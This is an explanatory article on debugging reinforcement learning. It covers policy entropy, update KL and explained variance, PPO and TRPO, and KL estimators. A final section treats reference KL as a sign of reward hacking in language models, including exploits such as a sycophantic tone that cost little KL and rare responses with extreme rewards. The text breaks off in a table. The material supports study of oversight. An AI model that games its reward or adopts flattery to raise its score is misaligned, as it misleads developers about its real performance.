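# Monitoring entropy, KL divergence and explained variance when debugging reinforcement learning

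## Schulman's advice and the three statistics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a conversation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. The part that chooses actions is called the policy. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes the situation as input and assigns a probability to each possible action.

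Reinforcement learning often fails and the cause is usually hard to find, so people who train these systems log statistics about the process as well as the reward. Policy entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an update has moved the policy. Explained variance measures how well a second network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on two widely used training algorithms, recommended watching all three in talks in 2016 and 2017. Logging them is now routine. For example, *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, a documentation page for the open-source training library CleanRL, lists all three among the quantities the program logs.

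### How the training loop works

The three statistics belong mainly to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. Training goes round in a cycle. The current policy first attempts the task many times, and the program records each situation, action and reward. One complete attempt is a rollout. For every step of a rollout the program adds up the reward from that point to the end, and this sum is the return. The value function has its own prediction of the return from each situation. In the simplest version, subtracting the prediction from the return gives the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. The program then takes a small step in the policy's parameters to reduce

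loss = − average of [advantage × ln(probability of the action taken)].

The step raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions with a negative advantage. The program then fits the value function to the new returns, discards the rollouts and starts again with the updated policy.

Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) give an example of how crude an update can be. A simulated humanoid learning to walk is rewarded for forward velocity. In one attempt it falls forwards, and in another it takes a small step forward and then falls backwards. The update encourages falling forwards and discourages the attempt that contained a real step. With more rollouts, the good step would eventually appear in more successful attempts, but the update from any single batch is noisy.

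A reinforcement learning policy produces its own training examples, so a bad update can also spoil the next batch. A network that learns to label photographs has a fixed set of examples, so later updates can repair the damage. If one oversized update leaves the humanoid toppling over within a second on every attempt, the next batch contains only short falls. The following update then has no examples of longer walks to reinforce, and the policy may never recover. A milder form of the problem arises within a single cycle, because many algorithms take several steps on the same batch to save computing time. After the first step, the rollouts already come from a slightly outdated policy. According to course slides from UT Austin, a policy that shifts too far can lead to "terrible approximations" when the program keeps using the old data.

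### Why the loss and the reward are poor guides

A falling loss is very little evidence of progress in reinforcement learning, unlike in most machine learning, because each cycle computes the loss on a different set of rollouts. Advantages are also relative to the value function's predictions, so they can average zero for both a poor policy and an excellent one. Implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, commonly centre the advantages on zero. The policy's part of the loss then starts every cycle at zero, however good the policy is.

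The full PPO loss is even harder to interpret. The documentation of DI-engine, another open-source library, defines it as a weighted sum of the policy term and the value function's squared error, minus an entropy term. When an agent finds a new source of reward, the value function's old predictions become wrong, so the total loss can jump just as training starts to work. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* gives this as the typical reason that value loss rises early in training. The loss of GRPO, a later algorithm for language models, is similarly hard to interpret. According to *The post-training instrument cluster*, it can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run.

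People should always plot the reward during training, since it is what they want to raise, but it reveals faults late and does not identify their cause. A flat curve could equally result from a bug in the code or from a policy that has stopped exploring. Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, warned newcomers that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", meaning that the program runs without errors but the agent never learns. A rising curve does not prove the code correct either because, as Achiam adds, a program with a serious bug will sometimes work in one environment.

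In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes losing a couple of months to a mistake in how the program normalised rewards and image data, while the accuracy of the network that predicted rewards looked fine. Near the end of the project, Rahtz re-ran three copies of a job that had once succeeded and found that the same settings worked only one time in three.

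### The two talks

Schulman gave his advice at least twice, under titles that are easy to confuse. The workshop programme of NIPS (2016), a large annual machine learning conference, lists him as speaking at 10:00 on Friday 9 December 2016 in the workshop on deep reinforcement learning. The programme gives no title for the talk, but hindupuravinash (2016), in *NIPS 2016*, a list of the conference's talks, gives it as "The Nuts and Bolts of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research". The second talk was a lecture at a two-day course in Berkeley on 26 and 27 August 2017. Its title is "Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Experimentation" in both the course programme, Deep RL Bootcamp (2017), and a listing published that October by the blog Nuit Blanche (2017).

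williamFalcon (2017), who attended the Berkeley course, wrote the lecture down as a list of short tips in *DeepRLHacks* and gave the list the title of the earlier talk. The wording and round figures in the notes may differ from what Schulman said. Besides the three statistics, Schulman recommended running several random seeds, looking at the minimum and maximum return as well as the mean, and watching episode length, which can show that an agent is losing more slowly before it ever wins.

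### Entropy

For a policy π in situation s, the entropy is

H = − Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Training programs report the average over the situations in a batch, in units called nats. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, which is the most that two actions can have. At probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) the entropy is 0.33, about as much randomness as an even choice among 1.4 actions. A policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero.

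Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, and the policy is generally a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is 1.42 for σ = 1 and −0.88 for σ = 0.1. Negative entropy is normal here and means only that the curve is narrow.

According to williamFalcon's notes, Schulman advised looking at entropy "really carefully". If it falls too fast, the policy is becoming deterministic and will not explore. A policy whose entropy does not fall at all is still acting more or less at random and cannot be good. To keep entropy from falling too fast, Schulman suggested a penalty on KL divergence or an entropy bonus, a term in the loss that favours randomness. He also advised initializing the network's final layer at or near zero, so that the first policy is as random as possible.

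The notes contain no figure for "too fast", and one figure probably couldn't suit every task. Some of the fall in entropy comes from learning. A good policy should end up with low entropy where one action is clearly right, but the same entropy halfway through training on a harder task would be a bad sign. An earlier successful run on the same task is a better comparison. Schulman kept a few familiar environments for this purpose, including a simulated hopping robot whose normal pace of learning he knew.

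Rahtz, who had Schulman's talk for reference, found policy entropy "much more sensitive than per-episode rewards" as a sign of whether training was making progress. This is one person's experience on one project, but it makes sense because entropy changes as soon as the policy starts to prefer some actions to others, which can happen well before that preference increases reward.

Schulman cared more about entropy over states, meaning the variety of situations the agent reaches, than about action entropy, but he had no good way to calculate state entropy. Action entropy can be high when state entropy is low. A robot that picks a random direction every hundredth of a second has very high action entropy but stays roughly where it started, because the small movements cancel out. Its logged entropy would look healthy even though it explored almost nothing. Schulman also remarked that the length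 of a time step determines how far random motion carries an agent. Lengthening the step is therefore sometimes a better cure than adding randomness.

### Update KL

The update KL compares the policy just before an update with the policy just after it:

D = Σ π_old(a|s) ln [π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s)],

again averaged over situations. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy takes probability away from actions that the old one used. A move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) has an update KL of about 0.005. For a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51, a hundred times as much. With the two policies in the opposite order the result is 0.37, so a log should make clear which order it uses. Programs usually estimate the quantity from the sampled actions instead of working out the whole sum.

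The learning rate can't replace this measurement, because the same change in a network's parameters can barely affect its behaviour or change it drastically. Entropy can't replace it either. If a policy's action probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), its entropy stays at 0.33, but the update KL is 1.76.

In williamFalcon's notes, a KL of 0.01 is "very small" and 10 is "too much". For two equally likely actions, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to one action's probability rising from 50% to about 57%, and a KL of 10 to one falling from 50% to about one in two billion. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to a shift in the mean of 0.14 standard deviations. A KL of 10 corresponds to a shift of about 4.5, after which the new policy would hardly ever choose the actions the old one chose.

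By the time KL reaches the upper figure, therefore, the policy is already ruined, and it is far too late to intervene. Common practice is to keep KL near the lower figure. The PPO program in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* documentation stops early on a batch based on an approximate KL, with a default target of 0.01. The move to (0.9, 0.1) produces a KL about fifty times that target, although it falls well between the two figures in the notes.

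A KL of 0.01 per action adds up to about 10 over a rollout of 1,000 actions, so the same update can look very small or dangerously large depending on whether the program averages over steps or sums them. People who train language models also measure KL divergence between other pairs of policies, such as the current model and a frozen copy of the starting model, so a logged value labeled only "KL" could refer to any of these.

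### Explained variance

The third statistic concerns the value function. TensorAeroSpace's *TensorBoard Metrics*, a list of logged quantities for an aerospace control library, has the usual formula:

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return).

Suppose four situations have returns of 0, 0, 10 and 10, which have a variance of 25. Predictions of 1, 1, 9 and 9 leave errors with a variance of 1, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. A constant prediction gives an explained variance of 0. Predictions of 10, 10, 0 and 0 are high where the returns are low and low where they are high, so the errors have a variance of 100 and the explained variance is −3.

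The score matters for the policy because advantages are computed from these errors. In the example, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 with the good predictions, −5, −5, 5 and 5 with a constant prediction of 5, and −10, −10, 10 and 10 with the backwards predictions. A value function with a negative score adds noise that a constant prediction would have avoided. According to the notes, Schulman took a negative score to mean that the value function may be overfitting or noisy and that its settings probably need tuning. walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* says a failed value function gives the policy "garbage learning signals". If the value function's loss never falls, the glossary suggests checking the scale of the rewards, the network's capacity, and the masks, which mark the steps that count towards the loss.

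Explained variance does not detect a constant error. Predictions of 100, 100, 110 and 110 for the same four returns are all too high by exactly 100, but because the errors do not vary, the score is a perfect 1. Every advantage is then −100, and the update pushes down the probability of whichever actions the policy took. The constant cancels out over unlimited data, and centring the advantages removes it in a simple case like this one, but in a small batch without centring it adds a lot of noise. Comparing the average prediction with the average return reveals the error.

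A high score can mislead in other ways. In DI-engine's version of PPO, the target for the value function is its own earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage. Using these targets in the formula instead of true returns partly compares the predictions with themselves, which may make the score too high. The returns of a policy that fails consistently are also easy to predict, so the score can be near 1 even if the agent has learned nothing useful. If every rollout earns the same return, the variance in the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. A low score can also have a harmless cause, such as an untrained value function in the first few cycles or a task that involves a lot of luck.

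Each statistic is incomplete, so they are more useful when read together. Very low entropy, a tiny update KL, high explained variance and a flat reward together suggest that the policy has settled on poor behavior, while any one of those readings could come from a run that has finished learning. The PyTorch guide links several entropy patterns to likely causes. For example, sudden steps in the entropy curve usually come from the learning rate, the size of the gradients, the design of the observations or actions, or a bug.

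| Reading | Likely fault | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy drops sharply in the first updates | The policy commits before it has tried the alternatives | Final-layer initialisation, then reward scale and entropy bonus |
| Entropy stays at its starting level | No useful signal reaches the policy, or the entropy bonus is too strong | Whether any rollout earns more than the others |
| Entropy jumps suddenly | Unstable updates or a bug | Learning rate and gradient size |
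| Update KL is far above its target | Steps are too large | Learning rate and number of passes over each batch |
| Update KL is near zero and the reward is flat | Updates hardly change the policy | Whether the advantages are all close to zero |
| Explained variance stays negative | The value function is overfitting or noisy | Reward scale, masks and value-function settings |
| Explained variance is near 1 and the reward is flat | The policy fails predictably, or the predictions share a constant error | Minimum and maximum return, and average prediction against average return |

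## Tests on simulated control tasks and ways to estimate KL

### From measuring KL to limiting it

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which uses KL divergence to limit how far each update can move the policy. Schulman later advised people to monitor KL divergence. TRPO is based on a theorem about how large a step is safe.

The theorem compares the return that a new policy would really earn, η, with an estimate, L, that a program can calculate from the old policy's rollouts. L allows for the new policy's different actions but assumes that it will still meet the same situations. The further the policy moves, the worse this assumption becomes. The theorem limits the error:

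η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × D_max, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here D_max is the largest update KL across all situations, ε is the size of the largest advantage, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the advantages are exact, always picking the policy that maximizes the right-hand side can never lower the return.

With γ at 0.99, C is 39,600ε, so a D_max of only 0.01 gives a penalty of 396ε, while L can gain at most 100ε. Keeping the guarantee would require tiny steps, so Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on KL. They also averaged the KL over situations, because enforcing a separate limit in each one was impractical. In their experiments the average limit worked about as well as the strict one, but the theorem does not cover it.

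TRPO is complicated to run. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient steps, so they tried two versions of PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Both use the ratio r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). The clipped version multiplies the advantage by r but ignores any further gain once r leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 adds nothing more to the objective.

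The other version subtracts β times the update KL from the objective. After each update, the program compares the KL with a target. It halves β if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles β if the KL is above 1.5 times the target. For a target of 0.01, the thresholds are about 0.0067 and 0.015. Researchers later used this kind of adjustable penalty to train language models.

Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three random seeds per robot. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with no limit on the update averaged −0.39, mainly because the half-cheetah, a running robot, did far worse than random. The best clipped version scored 0.82. The adaptive penalty scored 0.74 with a target of 0.01, and slightly less with targets of 0.003 and 0.03. A fixed β of 3 scored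 0.72, so the automatic adjustment added little here. Having some limit clearly mattered, but three seeds are too few to rank the limits firmly.

Early stopping is a third way to act on the statistic. OpenAI's PPO program uses it in addition to clipping, which removes the gain from pushing a ratio further but does not pull the ratio back.

In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective. The coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping range. On five MuJoCo tasks, the two losses produced indistinguishable training curves.

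If a program keeps adjusting β to hold KL near 0.01, a flat KL curve mostly confirms that the controller works. Problems are more likely to show up in β or, with early stopping, in the number of passes the program completes on each batch before stopping.

### Gradients and value networks under inspection

In *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether TRPO and PPO, by then widely used, behaved as the theory assumed. They began with the gradient, the direction in which an update should move the policy's parameters. Standard implementations estimate it from about 2,000 state–action pairs. The researchers took a partly trained policy, estimated its gradient ten times from fresh rollouts, and compared the results with a far more accurate estimate from ten million pairs. They measured agreement with cosine similarity,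 which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

At the usual sample size, the gradient estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the accurate gradient, even in agents whose reward was still rising. Agreement was worst on the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, and declined as training went on. Ilyas and colleagues left open why training works anyway. Perhaps a slight bias in the right direction adds up over many updates while much of the noise cancels. Update KL measures only the length of a step, so a run can hold KL at exactly 0.01 while its individual steps point in almost any direction.

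They then examined the value network on a simulated walking robot. As in DI-engine's PPO, its training targets were its own earlier predictions plus estimated advantages. On data held out from training, the network's predictions closely matched these targets but differed from the true values by about 50%.

Such targets can greatly inflate explained variance. Suppose the true returns are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the network predicts 4, 4, 6 and 6. The advantage estimates depend partly on the network's predictions for later states, which may have the same errors, so they may correct only a little of the error. If the estimates are −0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the targets are 3.6, 3.6, 6.4 and 6.4. Explained variance is then 0.92 against the targets and 0.36 against the true returns. Scoring the predictions against complete returns from new rollouts avoids the problem, although those returns are noisier.

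The study reported relative error, not explained variance, so its 50% figure does not translate into a particular score. For example, predictions that are all exactly half the true return are also off by 50%, but their explained variance is 0.75. A poor value network can still be useful. With 2,000 samples, the network made the gradient estimates only marginally less noisy than using no value function, whereas a value function fitted to 500,000 samples reduced the noise much more. But agents trained without a value function finished with almost ten times less reward than those trained with one. A mediocre explained variance may therefore be worth improving even if it is not the reason a run fails.

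Ilyas and colleagues also found that the average KL can be small even when the policy changes a lot in some situations. TRPO kept the average within its limit, but the largest KL in a single situation was several orders of magnitude higher. For example, if 999 situations have a KL of 0.005 and one has a KL of 5, the average is still only 0.01. PPO's ratios also regularly went outside the clipping range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of the first step on each batch, so clipping has no effect on that step, which can overshoot by any amount.

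PPO kept its average KL under control, but a simpler version with the same clipping did not. That version lacked several refinements in the standard implementation, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The stability that people attributed to clipping therefore came at least partly from these refinements. Anyone who changes one of them should check KL again, even if the clipping range stays the same. Logging the maximum KL and the maximum ratio alongside the average adds little overhead and would reveal the local changes.

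### Too little entropy and too much

In *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lehmann (2024) ran an experiment with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that has no limit on KL and normally makes a single pass over each batch. On the half-cheetah task, A2C needed an entropy bonus. When the bonus was too small, the policy eventually collapsed and the KL between successive policies rose sharply.

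For a Gaussian policy, the same change in the mean produces a larger KL when entropy is low. If the mean moves by d and the standard deviation σ stays the same, the update KL is d²/(2σ²). Moving the mean by 0.1 therefore gives a KL of 0.005 when σ is 1, but 0.5 when σ is 0.1. This probably explains part of what happened to A2C, and it is a reason to plot entropy and KL together.

A second experiment varied the number of passes over each batch. With five passes, both A2C and the even simpler REINFORCE collapsed on the half-cheetah, with KL rising sharply and reward dropping abruptly. With two passes, they still collapsed, but later. In the same study, PPO stayed stable with ten passes and no entropy bonus.

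Lehmann does not discuss whether KL rose before reward fell, which matters if KL is to be used as an early warning. The ablations also cover only one task, but they do show that a sensible alarm level depends on the algorithm. With one pass per batch, A2C and REINFORCE normally had a KL orders of magnitude below PPO's, so a threshold taken from PPO would miss the early part of a rise.

Keeping entropy high can also hurt performance. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a 10×10 maze with four possible moves, using 30 random seeds for each setting. Agents that received a reward for entropy generally learned the correct route but kept leaving it to explore unnecessarily. The researchers concluded that the entropy term seemed to do "more harm than good" there. The best final policy in this maze is deterministic, so an entropy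 curve that stayed high would have indicated failure.

Strong entropy terms helped in some of Chan and colleagues' other experiments. In a second maze, a nearby exit gave a reward of 1,000 and a more distant one gave 100,000. Agents had to explore past the first exit to find the second, and strong entropy terms worked best. But the policies stayed highly random even after the agents had found the better exit, and Chan and colleagues suggested reducing the entropy term over time. Among the standard robot tasks, strong entropy terms helped on the half-cheetah, which Lehmann also used, but gave the worst results on a reaching arm and a swimmer. Lehmann's collapse is therefore not a general argument for more entropy. The two studies used different algorithms, but together they fit Schulman's advice that entropy should fall, though not too fast.

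### Estimating KL from samples

These readings depend on how the program calculates KL. For Gaussian policies it can use an exact formula, and for policies with a few discrete actions it can sum over every action. Many programs store only the probability of the action the policy took, which is simpler, but they must then estimate KL from samples. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three ways to do this. For the update KL, the actions come from the old policy, and r is again the new probability divided by the old one.

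The first estimator, k1 = −ln r, comes directly from the definition of KL. Its expected value is exactly the KL, but about half of the individual values are negative, although KL itself never is. The positive and negative values therefore mostly cancel out when averaged.

The second estimator, k2 = ½(ln r)², is never negative. It is biased, but its expected value has the same curvature as the true KL where the policies coincide, so the bias is tiny for small updates.

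The third estimator removes the bias. The average of r over the old policy's actions is Σ π_old × (π_new/π_old) = Σ π_new = 1, so r − 1 averages zero. Adding any multiple of r − 1 to k1 therefore leaves the average unchanged and may reduce the noise. The best multiple is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose 1, which gives k3 = (r − 1) − ln r. Since ln r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative.

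When the probabilities of two actions change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), the ratios of new to old probability are 1.1 and 0.9. The k1 estimates are −0.095 and 0.105, which average to the KL divergence of 0.005. The k3 estimates are 0.0047 and 0.0054, so even one sample gives nearly the right answer.

Schulman tested the estimators with ten million samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, comparing that distribution with copies shifted by 0.1 and by 1. In the results below, the spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true KL.

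| Estimator | Spread at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.005 | Spread at KL 0.5 | Bias at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| k2 | 1.42 | 0.2% | 1.73 | 25% |
| k3 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |

Averaging n independent samples divides the spread by √n. Estimating a KL of 0.005 with a standard error of 10% takes (20/0.1)² = 40,000 samples with k1 and (1.42/0.1)², or about 200, with k3. With a batch of 2,000, the error is about 45% for k1 and 3% for k3. Successive steps of a rollout resemble each other, so real programs need more samples. An early-stopping rule that uses k1 on small batches will often stop, or fail to stop, because of noise.

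k3 loses its advantage when the policies are far apart. For two bell curves with unit variance and means a distance d apart, the variance of k1 is d² and the variance of k3 is e^(d²) − 1 − d². These are equal at a KL of about 0.63. At a KL of 2, the standard deviation of k3 is about 3.5 times the true KL, while that of k1 equals the true KL, because a few actions with huge probability ratios dominate the k3 average. k3 is a good choice for tracking ordinary updates, but it gives only a rough estimate of the height of a spike during a collapse.

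### Using an estimate in the loss

A KL estimator that is accurate for monitoring can still push training in the wrong direction when it becomes part of the loss. This happens when the penalty measures the KL from the current policy to a fixed reference and the samples come from the current policy. Here r is the reference probability divided by the current one. Changing the policy changes both r for each sampled action and how often each action is sampled, but automatic differentiation of an already sampled batch accounts only for the change in r.

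For a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and a current policy of (0.9, 0.1), the slope of the true KL with respect to the first action's probability is ln 9, or 2.20. Differentiating k1 gives 1/0.9 when the policy samples the first action and −1/0.1 when it samples the second. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these cancel to zero, so k1 adds noise to the update but no penalty on average. The average slope of k2 is the correct 2.20. For k3 it is 4.44, which is the slope of the KL in the opposite order, from the reference to the policy. The slopes of k2 and k3 almost agree when the policy is near the reference, but here the k3 slope is about twice the correct value.

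The estimator with the right gradient is therefore k2, the only biased one of the three. For PPO's penalty on the update KL, k1 and k3 both have the correct average gradient, because the samples come from the old policy, which stays fixed during the update. If a program subtracts the KL from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, k1 gives the correct update on average, because the policy-gradient formula accounts for the change in sampling.

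For language models, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes an estimator that reduces noise through Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average. The estimator still samples a text, but at each position it computes the KL over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one. It is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the standard sampling estimator (k1). This guarantee does not cover k3.

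The paper also derives a matching estimator for the gradient. In experiments that trained language models to control the sentiment of their text, this estimator made training more stable and more often produced models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL. The method needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas k1, k2 and k3 need them only for the sampled token.

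## Distance from the starting model as a sign of reward hacking

Researchers added a second use of KL divergence when they began training language models on human feedback. The reference KL compares the current policy with a frozen copy of the model that training started from, so unlike the update KL, it reflects the whole run so far. Developers log it and also subtract it from the reward as a penalty. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting point has less room for reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted.

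### The penalty and its controller

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write summaries and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of several sample texts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained GPT-2 to raise the predicted score. A reward model is most reliable on texts like those it learned from, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a reduced reward:

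R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the current policy and ρ the frozen model. The reference KL is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the frozen model has 2.3β subtracted from its reward. The penalty also kept the text readable; without it, a model meant to sound positive produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

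Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

β grows by 2% at each update if KL is at least 20% above the target, and shrinks by 2% if KL is at least 20% below it. For 24-token continuations, the targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text.

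By 2026 many developers had dropped the penalty, especially where a program checks the answers. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model at all. In experiments for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

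Some people still log KL from the reference model after dropping the KL penalty. Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with the penalty coefficient β set to zero. The reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates, which Lambert describes as healthy. Lambert adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

### True reward rises, then falls

Much of the case for monitoring reference KL comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. During policy training, the true reward rose and then fell while the smaller model's score remained high, a decline they called overoptimization.

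For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true reward well:

true reward = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The square root is a natural choice because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. The true reward peaks where the slope is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1, and returns to its starting level at ln d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. For example, if the true reward peaked at 20 nats, the formula predicts that the whole gain would be gone at about 148 nats.

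For a fixed reward model and training method, reference KL was therefore a good guide to when to stop. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak to a higher KL. But finding the peak requires some measure of true reward, and a KL limit found with one method does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL to get a similar improvement.

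In these experiments, runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of true reward against KL. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL, much like stopping early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the score from the smaller reward model but produced no measurable gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

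The curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues also warned that the trends might not hold once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their models could not do.

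### Forgetting and failure to learn

Reference KL also helps predict how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of performance on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept more of their earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to those models staying closer to the starting model.

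In a toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothing. A curve based on KL alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language model experiments, R² was 0.71, which is still strong. For the toy task, the researchers also constructed training labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance from the starting model matters more than the algorithm.

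The paper measures KL on prompts from the new task, so a developer can use this measurement without testing every old skill. However, its KL runs from the starting model to the trained one, the opposite order from the usual penalty.

A reference KL that stays near zero is also informative, because it means the model is hardly changing. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a looped language model, which passes each token through the same block of layers several times. In a run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KL rose from an average of 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.3%. In a run on MATH, a harder set, KL reached only 0.003 and accuracy did not measurably change.

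The model in the MATH run already solved about 77% of its practice attempts. In many groups, all or nearly all attempts earned the same reward, which left almost no advantages to learn from. The two runs started from different checkpoints and used different tasks, so they do not provide a threshold for KL. In four further runs with a tenth of the learning rate, KL stayed near 0.0002 and none of the models clearly improved. Low KL was an easy-to-check sign that these runs were not making progress, but a rising KL would not have shown whether a model was learning mathematics or learning to cheat.

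### Rare responses with extreme rewards

The reward can be untrustworthy even when the reference KL is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL while being no better than the starting model.

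The proof works by making very rare responses slightly less rare. Suppose the starting model produces a response with an error above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy does so with probability 10/t but otherwise behaves as before. Those responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. For t = 1,000, their probability rises from one in a million to 1%, and the KL is 0.08. For t = 100,000, it rises from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand, and the KL is only 0.0013. If rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4.

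Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors do not seem to be independent of it.

Their tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Reference KL would easily reveal this kind of exploit. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, also rules out the extreme values the proof needs. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about relying on KL for future reward models, and does not explain reward hacking on pass-or-fail tasks.

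### Exploits that cost little KL

A more common problem is an exploit that the starting model already uses occasionally. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues that a policy can adopt something like a sycophantic tone with very little effect on total KL, because KL does not distinguish between good and bad changes. The survey does not measure this effect, but the size is easy to work out.

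Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses contain an exploit, and all of the trained model's responses do. If nothing else changes, each response with the exploit becomes 100 times as likely, so the reference KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats per response. For a 500-token response, that is 0.009 nats per token. The total would fit within either of the 2019 targets, which applied to continuations of only 24 tokens.

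A harmless change in style can produce a larger KL divergence. If the model is equally likely to choose either of two words at every token and training shifts the odds to 60:40, the KL is 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats over 500 tokens.

| Change in behavior | KL per response (nats) | KL per token over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit goes from 1% to 50% of responses | 1.6 | 0.003 |
| Exploit goes from 1% to 100% of responses | 4.6 | 0.009 |
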